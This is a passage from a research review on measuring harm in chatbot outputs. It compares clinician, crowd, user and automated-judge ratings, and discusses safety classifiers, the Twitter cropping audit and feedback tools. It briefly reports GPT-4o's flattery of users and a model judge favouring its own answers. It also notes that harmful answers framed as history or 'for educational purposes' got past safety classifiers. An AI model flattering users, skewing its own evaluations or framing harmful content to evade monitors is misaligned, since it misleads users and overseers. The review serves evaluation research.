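A likely reason is that psychiatrists accept different levels of risk and disagree about how firmly a chatbot should direct people to emergency help. Pushing everyone towards a crisis line may end a conversation that was helping, but continuing to chat may delay urgent care. The psychiatrists saw one message and one answer, so they had to imagine the user, and they never learned what happened next. These differences in caution would matter less for a question about organising homework. But the gap between suicide and attention-deficit disorder was only 0.137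 points on a five-point scale, and Jafari and colleagues did not test the explanation directly.

### OpenAI's agreement figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports agreement figures that look much better. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to users in serious mental health situations, and agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. The company called this agreement fair but did not publish a statistic corrected for chance.

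The 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians can't be compared directly with 0.269, because the percentages include agreement by chance. At 74% agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if each clinician called half the answers undesirable, but 0.19 if each called only a fifth undesirable. The DisaBench raters agreed a similar 73% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.31.

An intraclass correlation depends on how much the answers differ, and converting it into percent agreement requires knowing which scores count as acceptable. For example, if an answer needs a boundaries score of at least 3 to pass, A and C agree on at most 8% of the answers, because A passes all of them and C fails nearly all. If a 2 is enough, the same scores give at least 92% agreement.

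Disagreement among clinicians is less of a problem for OpenAI's main finding, that the new GPT-5 model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. A strict clinician and a lenient one could disagree about many answers and still both prefer the new model, provided that each judged both models. But whether a particular answer about suicide was judged acceptable could easily depend on which clinician the company asked.

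### Matching raters to the harm

One proposed solution is to match raters more closely to the harm, for example by asking blind people to rate answers about blindness. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) did this with seven short stories written by GPT-4o, each about a person with a particular kind of disability doing a job or task. For each story, 15 to 18 people with that kind of disability judged every sentence. All 110 raters had a degree and some training related to disability or diversity.

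Agreement was still low, with Fleiss's kappa ranging from 0.175 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.396 for the one about intellectual or learning disabilities. The values are low partly because Fleiss's kappa ignores the order of answers on a graded scale. A statistic that accounts for the order gave 0.246 to 0.535. Each story had only five to eight sentences, so these figures are rough.

One sentence describes Emily, a blind character, feeling "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of fresh coffee fills the room. In a follow-up survey, 33% of participants thought the sentence was ableist because it treated making coffee as an achievement. The rest, who had the same kind of disability and the same definition of ableism, did not object. A majority vote of these raters would discard the objection, as would a vote of the general public.

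Matching raters can therefore bring in people who notice a harm, but the company still has to decide how many objections are enough. With 15 raters, a flag rate of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so even a well-matched panel gives only a rough estimate of what share of such raters would object.

### Reporting groups separately

Another option is to publish each group's ratings instead of averaging them. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before they start rating, so a company can see who objected and why. Separate results would have shown that C's low scores for boundaries were mostly about missing disclaimers, which an overall average hides.

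The available samples are too small to show what any group thinks. Even the groups in DICES were small, and DisaBench had only four raters. A separate result for "safety-first psychiatrists" would currently describe one person. Being Deaf or hard of hearing was one of the areas Kim and colleagues tested, but none of them had direct experience of it. The story experiment also shows that people with the same kind of disability can disagree a lot, so a single figure for each group could hide as much disagreement as a single figure for everybody.

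Jafari and colleagues also propose that when experts disagree about an answer, it should go to a human reviewer or the chatbot should be more cautious on that subject. This avoids treating the average rating as the truth, but 27% of responses on DisaBench would go to review. The reviewer would need enough relevant experience to recognise the harm, and could still disagree with the next reviewer.

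### Writing down the standard

Detailed written standards have produced the highest agreement so far. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a safety test for chatbots talking to people who may be suicidal. Six experienced clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked clearly and directly about suicidal thoughts. Their answers determined the ratings on five aspects of safety.

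Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians gave the same rating 74.7% of the time, which is similar to OpenAI's figure, although these clinicians chose among four ratings instead of two. The form also gave automated checks definite criteria to apply. Four language models using it caught 77% to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus placed in the most harmful category. *VERA-MH* (2026) credits narrower questions and a flow structure with helping language models reach at least 0.77 agreement with clinicians.

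The form settles the question that divided A and C by classing a chatbot's failure to remind users that it is an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause much harm. A clinician who considers the reminder essential can still follow the form, and will then give the same rating as colleagues who don't consider it essential. The high agreement therefore doesn't show that the rule is right.

The comparison with the three psychiatrists is also uneven. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and received feedback on their consistency after every 30 conversations. They judged whole conversations, with simulated users ranging from no suicide risk to immediate danger, and this variety may have made it easier to agree. Even so, the most common disagreement between two clinicians, at 27.5% of all disagreements, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

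Such a form would be harder to write for pity. A company could tell raters to flag any answer that praises a disabled person for an ordinary activity, and they would probably agree more often. But the company would first have to decide whether Emily's satisfaction with her coffee counts, and most of the matched raters did not object to it. People who had never noticed the problem might leave it out of the rule, and raters following that rule would then agree that the sentence was harmless. Disabled contributors could veto DisaBench's categories, which is a partial safeguard because it gave the people affected a say in what counts as harm before rating began.

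## People and automated judges rating the same outputs

A company can give written criteria to software as easily as to people. Language models did fairly well with the suicide-safety form, but that study didn't test whether paid raters with the same form would have done better. Several studies have had people and software judge the same material. Their human raters were crowdworkers, students, researchers or other recruits, so the results don't show how software compares with ordinary users pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

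### How automated checks reach a verdict

A *safety classifier* estimates the probability that an output breaks a policy, and its operator sets the threshold for flagging it. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three classifiers. Google's ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and the researchers counted an output as unsafe if the probability for any of these four policies exceeded 0.5. Meta's Llama Guard uses a broader list of hazards and gives a single verdict. WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, covers privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

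A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions for rating outputs. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to call a response unsafe if it contained or encouraged "harmful, illegal, unethical, dangerous, or manipulative content", and included three worked examples. A company can change the standard just by editing the instructions, whereas a classifier may need new training.

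The wording of the prompt can change how closely an automated judge's ratings match people's. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) asked several models to rate how unsafe conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5. Telling GPT-4 to analyse each conversation before scoring it raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.47 to 0.59, but the same change lowered the correlation for Meta's Llama 3.1 from 0.58 to 0.53.

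### Matching the crowd and catching harm

Researchers often test an automated judge by checking whether it agrees with the majority of human raters, but this measures detection only if the majority is right. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are harmful, and the majority flags 10 of those 20 and nothing else. A judge that matches the majority on every output would miss half of the harmful ones, yet it would score higher on agreement (100%) than a judge that flags exactly the 20 harmful outputs (90%).

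In an early test of this kind, Movva and colleagues had five models judge the 350 conversations in DICES-350 and compared each model's verdicts with the share of 112 paid raters who had called each conversation unsafe. GPT-4, the best of the five, correlated at 0.59 with that share, compared with 0.51 for the median rater and 0.72 for the average of three randomly chosen raters. So GPT-4 was a good substitute for one rater but not for a panel of three. All five models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

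GPT-4 and the majority of raters disagreed on 48 conversations, mostly in two predictable ways. GPT-4 passed 27 that the majority had flagged, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given bland advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. GPT-4 flagged 21 that the majority had passed, and 15 of these contained a biased statement, such as a positive stereotype, or a neutral reply to a hateful remark. Random error in the human ratings can't explain these disagreements, because when Movva and colleagues split the raters into two halves, their average ratings correlated at 0.95.

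DICES also has expert labels, which allow a rough estimate of how GPT-4 would have scored against the experts. If, as before, the experts called half of the conversations (175) unsafe, the crowd's majority caught 70 of these and missed 105.

- GPT-4 flagged only 21 conversations that the majority had passed, so it caught at most 21 of the 105.
- Of the 27 that GPT-4 passed and the majority flagged, at most 14 were conversations that the experts considered safe. At least 13 were therefore misses.
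- GPT-4 therefore caught at most 70 − 13 + 21 = 78 unsafe conversations, or 45%. If all 27 were misses and none of the 21 flags was right, it caught 43, or 25%.

The raters' majority verdict caught 40% of what the experts found. GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 86% of conversations, but it could still have caught slightly more of what the experts found than the majority did, or much less. This range is approximate because the expert comparison used 104 raters and 16 safety questions, while Movva and colleagues used 112 raters and five broader criteria.

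*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) reports a similar result with a newer model. Its researchers had 468 crowdworkers judge how well 900 AI responses supported the user's agency, with about five judgements per response. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the crowd's average at an alpha of 0.583, while individual crowdworkers had an alpha of only 0.320 with the average of the others. When the researchers read the cases where o3 and the crowd disagreed, they tended to side with o3. They suggest the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or spent too little time on each response. That is plausible, but the researchers had chosen o3 as their judge, so their opinion is not an independent check on it.

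### Asking people to check a judge's verdicts

Another approach is to show people outputs that a judge has already labelled and see how many labels they would change. Hashemzadeh and colleagues did this with 152 responses, half of which GPT-4o had called safe and half unsafe. Three people labelled each response. On average, they changed 11.33% of GPT-4o's "unsafe" labels to "safe", according to the paper, although its counts (7, 5 and 15 out of 76) average 11.8%. They changed fewer than 2% of the "safe" labels to "unsafe".

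The researchers conclude that GPT-4o is stricter than people. But the three people had co-written the paper and were checking the judge they had used to evaluate their own safety method. One of them also rejected three times as many "unsafe" verdicts as another.

The even split also makes GPT-4o's detection rate look better than it would be if unsafe responses were less common. In the sample, people called about 68 responses unsafe on average, and GPT-4o had flagged 67 of them (98%). If GPT-4o flagged 100 of 1,000 responses and each kind of verdict was wrong as often as before, about 88 of the flags would be right and about 16 of the 900 responses it passed would be unsafe. Its detection rate would then be 85%. That figure is uncertain because it depends on only four "safe" verdicts that somebody overturned.

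### Scoring both against an independent label

To find out whether people or software detect more harm, researchers need to score both against a reference label that comes from neither. Only two of these studies do so, and they cover different kinds of harm.

Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, tested mostly overt harm, such as bigotry, encouragement of crime and leaked personal information. Seventeen pairs of graduate students ranked three small models' answers to each of 984 prompts by harmfulness, giving harmless answers a zero. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B did the same task with the same criteria. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, ranked the answers to 85 of the prompts.

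On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the students' agreement with the experts was 0.66, compared with 0.57 for Claude, 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Llama. The models rated fewer answers as harmful than the students did. For a prompt about how to rob someone, Llama gave its highest harm rating to an answer that described only the setting, although another answer explained how to approach the victim.

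People did better on overt harm, but their margin over Claude is small for a sample of 85 prompts. The scale also doesn't correct for agreement expected by chance. The students were taking a course on language technology, so they may have been better raters than a typical crowd. A comparison with current models could easily turn out differently.

In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) looked at subtler failures in mental health chatbots, such as recommending "Anxiolyze-500", a drug that doesn't exist, or telling someone with thoughts of self-harm to talk to a friend without mentioning a crisis line. Only 87 of 4,418 responses contained invented information, and 124 of 3,368 left out something critical. The reference labels came from three people from different groups, such as clinicians, patients and caregivers. If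 the three didn't all agree, a senior expert decided.

Individual people had an average F1 of 0.536. Members of the public scored 0.667, patients 0.623 and licensed clinicians 0.426. A prompted automated judge was right about invented information only 54% of the time. Accuracy and F1 can't be compared directly, but 54% accuracy is poor on any mix of responses. If half the responses contain errors, it is close to what random guessing would achieve. If only 2% do, a judge that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

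The score for human raters is inflated, however, because the researchers tested 233 people and dropped everyone with an F1 below 0.2, which left 55. Some of those dropped had never been shown an error, but others had been shown errors and missed them. A company couldn't choose its raters this way unless it already had reference labels. The surprisingly low score for clinicians may also reflect the labels, since patients and caregivers helped decide what counted as an error.

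Hussain and colleagues got much better results from software by asking a language model for 15 narrow ratings of each response instead of asking whether it contained an error. The ratings included how much the response hedged and how plausible the names in it were. A conventional classifier then learned from the human labels how to combine the ratings. It reached an F1 of 0.717 for invented information and 0.637 for omissions, above the average person on both.

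This comparison may favour the classifier. Errors were rare, so the researchers used balanced sampling. If they balanced the test data as well as the training data, the classifier had an easier task than the people. A check that catches 60% of errors and flags 2% of good responses has an F1 score of 0.74 when half the responses contain errors, but 0.47 when only 2% do.

Narrow questions also worked well for Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*. They wrote seven yes-or-no questions about replies to people with psychosis, such as whether a reply validated the person's delusion. Two people answered the questions for 64 replies, agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, and settled their disagreements by consensus. Three language models agreed with that consensus at kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56.

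The best model had a kappa of 0.75 with the consensus, while the 0.80 measures how well the two people agreed with each other. If each person's label was kept in about half of their disagreements, either one alone would have a kappa of about 0.90 with the consensus, which is the fairer comparison with the model's 0.75. The study included no crowdworkers, so it can't show whether they would have done better or worse than the models.

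### Models that agree with each other

Automated judges often agree with one another more than people do. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had six language models label nearly 100,000 posts on the social network X about the 2024 US election. Thirty-four crowdworkers labelled a random sample of 1,000 posts, with three people labelling each post. The table gives Cohen's kappa for three of the five labels.

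| Label | Between models | Between workers | Each model against the workers' majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.28 to 0.46 |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.26 to 0.37 |

The other two labels, sensationalism and satire, show the same gap between models and workers. For those two, the paper prints identical figures for every model's agreement with the workers, which looks like a copying error.

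These were posts on a social network rather than chatbot outputs, and a label such as "speculation" doesn't always mean harm. The results still help in judging how far to trust agreement between models. The models may have agreed because they applied the definitions more carefully than the workers did, but models that learn from much of the same text can also make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may overlap or be biased. Without independent labels, they can't tell how often the models were wrong together.

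Part of the workers' disagreement came from differences in outlook, since their political ideology was associated with whether they labelled a post as speculation. A company using a panel of models with a kappa of 0.58 instead would get less warning that the label was politically contested.

Atil and colleagues' results show why agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. On the 85 prompts with expert rankings, the three models agreed with one another at 0.68 to 0.78 but with the experts at only 0.44 to 0.57. This fits Kohli's finding that nine automated judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

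Pooling models' votes adds little. In Reese and colleagues' study, a vote of three models had a kappa of 0.74, slightly below the best model alone. In Wang and colleagues' study, a vote of three models generally improved agreement with the workers, but a vote of five did slightly worse than a vote of three.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), language models and medical specialists compared the same anonymous answers from several AI systems, judging quality rather than harm specifically. They generally agreed on which system was best but not on how to rank the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had an average correlation of −0.200 with the specialists', which means it ordered more pairs of systems the opposite way than the same way. Combining the models raised the average correlation only to −0.067.

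### Automated judges that disagree

Automated judges don't always agree, either. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's study, five small open models answered 346 harmful questions, sometimes with Wikipedia articles to draw on. Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed on which answers were unsafe with a kappa of 0.66, but each agreed with ShieldGemma at only 0.47 or 0.48. The share of all answers that they flagged was fairly similar, while the shares for particular harms were often very different:

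| Kind of question | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All questions | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

None of ShieldGemma's four policies is about fraud, which probably explains most of the first row. A company that used only ShieldGemma would conclude that its chatbot almost never helped scammers. How well automated checks compare with people therefore depends on which check a company chooses and whether that check's policies cover the harm.

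Some harmful answers got past most of the classifiers, including some that gave the requested information but presented it as history or said it was for educational purposes only. The researchers found these by separately testing whether each answer contained the harmful information. One Claude model summarised the expected answer to each question from a Wikipedia article, and another compared the small models' answers with that summary. People agreed with the second model's verdicts on 95% to 96% of a sample of 100. Software seems to be very good at judging whether an answer matches a reference answer, and less good at judging whether it is harmful.

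Prompted judges can also disagree about how common harm is. Hashemzadeh and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 evaluate Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Given the same instructions, GPT-4o rated 17.4% of Mistral-7B's responses safe, and Claude rated 36.4% safe. Both judges rated the researchers' largest safety-trained version far higher, at 90.8% and 95.3%. A company could use either judge to see that the new version was safer, but it couldn't rely on either for the actual rate of harm.

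### How people and software compare

The evidence on each point is uneven, and some of it comes from inference instead of a direct comparison.

| | People | Automated judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overt harm | Measured: students matched expert rankings at 0.66 | Measured: three 2024 models matched them at 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Subtle harm | Measured: selected raters had an F1 of 0.536 on mental health errors | Measured: near chance or worse with one broad question, much better with narrow ones |
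| Unforeseen harm | Inferred: people can object without a rule, but only if they notice | Inferred: judges often miss what their policy or instructions leave out |
| Cost of labelling 1,000 short posts | Inferred from average working time: about $130 for one worker | Measured: $0.05 to $8.97, depending on the model |
| Coverage | Measured: users rated 0.6% of turns in Google's coding assistant | Inferred from cost: a company can check every output |

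The row on unforeseen harm has the least evidence. The public complaints about ChatGPT's flattery suggest that people can report a problem that no test covers, but the trial ratings and the Claude ratings suggest that they often won't. An automated judge with broad instructions can also flag things that most people overlook, as GPT-4 did with positive stereotypes in DICES. A fair test would include a new kind of harm without telling the raters or whoever wrote the judge's instructions, then record whether the raters or the judge flagged it first.

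Software's clearest advantage is cost. At Wang and colleagues' prices, a model could check a million short posts for between $50 and about $9,000, while having one crowdworker check each post would cost $130,000. Both would cost more for chatbot answers, which are usually longer than posts.

People still have to check an automated judge's work. If a judge flagged 1% of the million posts, paying one worker to check every flag would cost about $1,300, which is more than it would cost to label all million posts with any of the four cheapest of the six models. Checking flags reveals only false alarms, so people also have to read outputs the judge passed to find the harm it missed. If one in 2,000 of those outputs is harmful, they would need to read about 6,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful output.

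## User reports and user-led audits

Users who report harm decide for themselves which outputs to complain about and what is wrong with them, whereas in the comparisons between people and software, researchers chose the outputs and wrote the questions. Users can therefore describe a problem that nobody has written a test for, as ChatGPT's users did when they complained publicly about GPT-4o's flattery. Unlike a thumbs-down, a report also contains a claim that somebody can check, such as "the preview keeps cutting out the Black person."

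Checking such a claim usually takes more than one output. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) quotes a definition of an *algorithm audit* as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about how it works and what effects it may have. Experts run most audits, but users can run them too because an audit doesn't require seeing the code.

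### How users tested Twitter's cropping tool

In 2018, Twitter (now X) began using a model to crop photos for previews. The model had learned from eye-tracking data to give each part of a photo a *saliency* score, which estimates how likely people are to look there first. The software cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point.

In September 2020, a researcher tweeted that the video-calling program Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. He posted a picture of the two of them side by side, and Twitter's preview showed only the researcher, who has lighter skin. When he swapped the two sides and posted the picture again, the preview still showed only him.

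*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how other users then joined in. One posted a long picture with Republican senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie and Obama's blue one might explain this, a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

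Shen and colleagues use the term *everyday algorithm auditing* for cases where users detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it normally. They divide it into four stages: a user notices a problem, the user tells others, the group develops and tests explanations, and the company fixes the problem. Many audits end before the last stage.

Some researchers argue that users find harms that professional auditors miss because users know things and encounter situations that no test team does. In one case they cite, a team spent months removing racial and gender bias from image-captioning software, but learned from users only after the launch that it labelled mosques and synagogues "churches".

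### What Twitter's own tests found

Twitter had tested the model before releasing it. NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020) reports that the company first responded to the McConnell example by saying its testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, but that it had more analysis to do.

Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explains that test. Staff joined two faces from different groups into one picture and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female.

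Two hundred trials are too few to reliably detect a small preference. A model with no preference would choose each group about 50% of the time, but chance could move the result by about seven percentage points either way. If the model really chose white faces over Black ones 54% of the time, a test of this size would have had less than a one-in-five chance of producing a statistically significant result, so finding "no evidence of bias" was weak evidence that the model was unbiased.

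Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) repeated the test for Twitter in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, using photos of celebrities and 10,000 random pairings for each comparison, which reduced the margin of error to about one point. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) lists the main results alongside users' reports.

| What users reported | What the 2021 analysis found |
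| --- | --- |
| The model favours white people over Black people | It chose the white person 54% of the time (57% among women, 52% among men) |
| It favours men over women | It chose the woman 58% of the time |
| It crops photos to women's bodies | At most 3 crops in 100 missed the head, for women and for men |

Users correctly identified the direction of the racial preference in these photos, although it was much smaller than the McConnell pictures suggested. They had the direction of the gender preference backwards. Their third complaint was based on real crops that cut off women's heads, but the analysis found no sign that the model favored women's bodies. When a crop missed the head, it usually centered on something like the number on a sports jersey.

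Even the racial result depended on the photos and how they were scored. When Yee and colleagues had the model score each photo separately instead of joining two together, the preference among men reversed to favour Black men, and the preference among women shrank. One Twitter user had run a more careful test than most, with 92 pairs of faces on a plain white background, and the model favoured the Black faces. Yee and colleagues suggest, in an explanation they call speculative, that the model may respond to contrast. Dark faces stand out against a light background, but most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, which make light faces stand out.

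Twitter decided to stop cropping most photos automatically. It began testing full display of standard-sized photos in March 2021 and extended this to everyone in May, along with an accurate preview for the person posting. Yee and colleagues argue that an equal rate of cropping would not have solved the problem. A crop that lands on a woman's jersey number still shows her body without her head, and people who see it don't know why the software chose it. Users had also complained that they had no say in how their pictures appeared, which measuring bias could not address.

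The users' reports were more useful than accurate, because they led Twitter to run a much larger test and to question whether it should crop photos this way at all.

### Why comparison matters

Some harms are visible only across many outputs. A preview that shows McConnell has nothing wrong with it on its own, so people rating previews one at a time would have no reason to mark it down, and an automated check of individual previews would have nothing to flag. Any harm would be in how often the previews show one group rather than another.

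The same is true of text. Suppose a chatbot advises a woman to ask for a salary of $90,000 and a man with the same job and experience to ask for $100,000. Both answers sound reasonable, and both users might press thumbs-up. The difference is visible only when somebody compares the two answers. Comparison can even reveal flattery that a user enjoys. If a user describes a quarrel first from their own side and then from the other person's, and the chatbot agrees both times, it is probably agreeing with whoever is asking.

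However, a difference between two outputs may be due to chance. The public examples on Twitter were a poor guide to the size of the problem because people are more likely to post striking results. Suppose 1,000 users each test a different pair of faces, and only those whose preview shows the white person post it. If the previews show each person equally often, about 500 examples appear. If they show the white person 54% of the time, about 540 appear. A reader couldn't tell these cases apart, and either number would look overwhelming. Reliably detecting a 54% rate takes about 1,200 different pairs, with every result counted. Repeating the McConnell test doesn't help, because the model produces the same result each time for the same picture.

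### WeAudit: a tool for finding and reporting harm

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a website they built to help users audit models that generate images from text. It shows the images from two prompts side by side and keeps a history of earlier ones. Users who don't know where to start can look at examples from expert audits and see which topics other users have reported on.

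A user who finds a problem fills in a form, which asks:

- what they saw in the images
- why it could be harmful, and to whom
- what the images would look like if the problem were fixed
- whether the report concerns their own identity or people they know.

Other users can discuss the report on a forum. In a separate verification step, people judge whether the report is clear and whether they understand why its writer considers the images harmful.

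Deng and colleagues tested the site with 45 students at an American university. The students spent 40 minutes auditing Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and could then use the forum for three weeks. They wrote 164 reports, and 17 students posted a total of 62 comments. The researchers asked the students to look for harm and let them choose the prompts, so they differed from both ordinary users who stumble on a problem and paid raters who judge assigned outputs.

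About 74% of the reports compared the results of different prompts. One student from Pakistan thought the images for "Pakistani people" looked fine until a comparison showed that they were of much lower quality than those for "Indian people". The student reported this as unfair. A rating collected before the comparison would presumably have been positive.

The study can't show how much the comparison feature helped, because there was no group without it. Students spent 83% of their auditing time on the comparison page, so it isn't surprising that most of their reports involved comparisons. The researchers also don't say whether anyone generated more images to check that the reported differences were real.

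Some of the differences could easily have been chance. One student mentioned getting six pictures for a prompt. Suppose two prompts each have a 50% chance of producing a poor image. With six images each, their counts of poor images will still differ by three or more about 15% of the time. The students tried an average of five sets of prompts per report. If each set were a pair like this, they would have about a 55% chance of finding at least one such gap.

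### How developers judged the reports

The researchers showed the reports to ten people who evaluate generative AI at companies, mostly large American ones. All of them said the reports gave useful insights into why users perceived harm. They particularly valued the explanations of why something was harmful and to whom, and one said the tool could help collect feedback "beyond just preferences". Several wanted to add the side-by-side comparison to their own evaluation tools.

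They also found the forum useful for setting priorities. One developer took other users' surprise at a report as a sign that the problem would attract attention if posted on Twitter. Deng and colleagues worry that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people harmed. Familiar stereotypes don't surprise users, so a company that prioritized surprising reports would put off fixing some of the most common harms.

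These developers judged reports about someone else's product and said what they would do with them. The study didn't track whether any report led to a fix. Dozens of the reports were also hard to interpret, partly because the form had no question about what the images were for. Pictures of "poor people" might be harmless in one setting and insulting in an advertisement.

### Why people may not report harm with a thumbs-down

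Most chat products offer users a much simpler feedback tool than WeAudit's form. Frik and colleagues, a team from Berkeley and eBay, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback on those features, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They had 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, assess some of the feedback tools. They then designed their own version and tested it with 13 eBay customers, who imagined running into a problem and showed how they would report it to the company.

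Participants who imagined an unhelpful or irrelevant answer readily chose the thumbs buttons. But some who imagined something more serious, such as a potentially harmful output, first looked for another way to give feedback, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. Some searched the menus for a way to report the problem or contact customer support, and some wanted to tell the chatbot directly. In UXBench's real sessions, too, users complained in words more often than they pressed dislike.

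If other users behave this way, thumbs-downs will undercount harm, and the undercount relative to other complaints will be largest when the harm is serious. Suppose that 10,000 users notice an irrelevant answer in a month, 1,000 notice a harmful one, and 5% of each group complain. Everyone complaining about irrelevance uses the thumbs, but only two-fifths of those complaining about harm do. The company receives 500 thumbs-downs for irrelevance and 20 for harm, so harm accounts for under 4% of its thumbs-downs but 9% of the problems that users noticed. The other 30 complaints about harm are in a support inbox or a chat log. If the company makes its "Report a problem" link easier to find, thumbs-downs for harm may fall even though the product is no safer.

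The menu of reasons that follows a thumbs-down can also make harmful outputs look rarer than they are. Frik and colleagues found that these menus always offered reasons such as irrelevance or inaccuracy, but only sometimes offered harm, bias or offensive content, and some put those options on a second screen. A user who can't find a suitable reason may choose "inaccurate" or give up, and the company will then record few harmful outputs even if there are many.

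Even when a reporting form includes the right words, users may understand them differently from the company. Participants in Frik and colleagues' study took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, not harassment, and those who chose "stereotyping or bias" also chose "offensive or inappropriate". The researchers recommend combining three such options into two, "offensive or biased" and "inappropriate or harmful". This makes the form easier to use, but a company that wants to count bias separately would have to read the written comments.

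They also recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for every kind of problem and adding a separate "Report a problem" option in a menu. Some participants couldn't tell how a flag beside the buttons differed from a thumbs-down. People generally overlook options in menus, but some participants with serious problems looked there first.

The study involved only 13 people, all eBay customers aged 36 to 70, responding to imagined problems. Frik and colleagues don't say how many skipped the thumbs buttons, so the two-fifths in the example is invented. The finding is a good reason for a company to check where its complaints about harm arrive, but it can't be used to correct the count.

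### What the number of reports depends on

Even if every complaint reached the same inbox, the total wouldn't reveal how common harm is. With *N* outputs, a base rate of harm *h*, and users' detection and false-alarm rates *d* and *f*, the expected number of reports is

$$R = N\,[\,h\,d + (1-h)\,f\,]$$

A company knows how many reports it receives and usually how many outputs its system produces, but not what share of those outputs are harmful, how often users report harmful outputs, or how often they mistakenly report harmless ones. Suppose it receives 100 reports from a million outputs. If all the reports are correct and users report one harmful output in ten, then one output in 1,000 is harmful. If all the reports are correct but users report only one harmful output in 1,000, then one output in ten is harmful. If users mistakenly report one harmless output in 10,000, there could be 100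 reports and no harmful outputs.

WeAudit's figures don't show how often bias appears in ordinary use either. The students wrote one report for every five sets of prompts, but they had chosen the prompts to expose bias. Ordinary requests, such as one for a picture of a lighthouse, would presumably produce far less of it.

The number of reports also depends heavily on what people pay attention to. In January 2019, 20 months before the tests with McConnell and Obama, a user pointed out that Twitter's preview of a news story had cut off both women's heads but neither man's. Hardly anyone joined in, and the complaint had little effect. Shen and colleagues note that the people who started the two audits had similarly large followings. They suggest that the Black Lives Matter protests may have made users more alert to racial bias in 2020, but leave the question open.

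Both complaints also came from people who were already dealing with a related subject. The researcher in 2020 was already tweeting about Zoom's failure to recognise a Black face, and the 2019 news story was about AI researchers, one of whom worked on responsible AI. Many other users must have seen similar crops without suspecting a problem.

What students paid attention to also shaped the WeAudit reports. Of the 205 labels they used for the affected groups, 69% were race or gender, even though the site highlighted neglected topics. Students who looked at more of the expert examples found more to report, but they often submitted slight variations on those examples. Deng and colleagues therefore have to give people enough help to begin without steering them too strongly towards harms that experts already know about.

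### How accurate reports are

Public attention is a poor guide to whether a complaint is true. Shen and colleagues compare two disputes about review websites. Small business owners accused Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. Their complaints got wide publicity and led to many lawsuits, but the lawsuits failed and nobody proved the bias. Booking.com users noticed that a hotel still scored 2.5 out of 10 when they gave it the lowest mark on every question. A researcher confirmed this and Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1, but the problem received little publicity.

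The business owners had money at stake and could talk to one another on Yelp's forum, while the hotel guests couldn't communicate on the site and had lost little. A campaign can therefore grow large because its members are organised or have a lot to lose, whether or not they are right. People can also submit false reports to embarrass a company or to get it to restrict answers they dislike. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

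Shen and colleagues' cases can't show how often users are right. The researchers started with well-known examples and found others by searching news and social media, so they were less likely to include audits that lost momentum or turned out to be mistaken.

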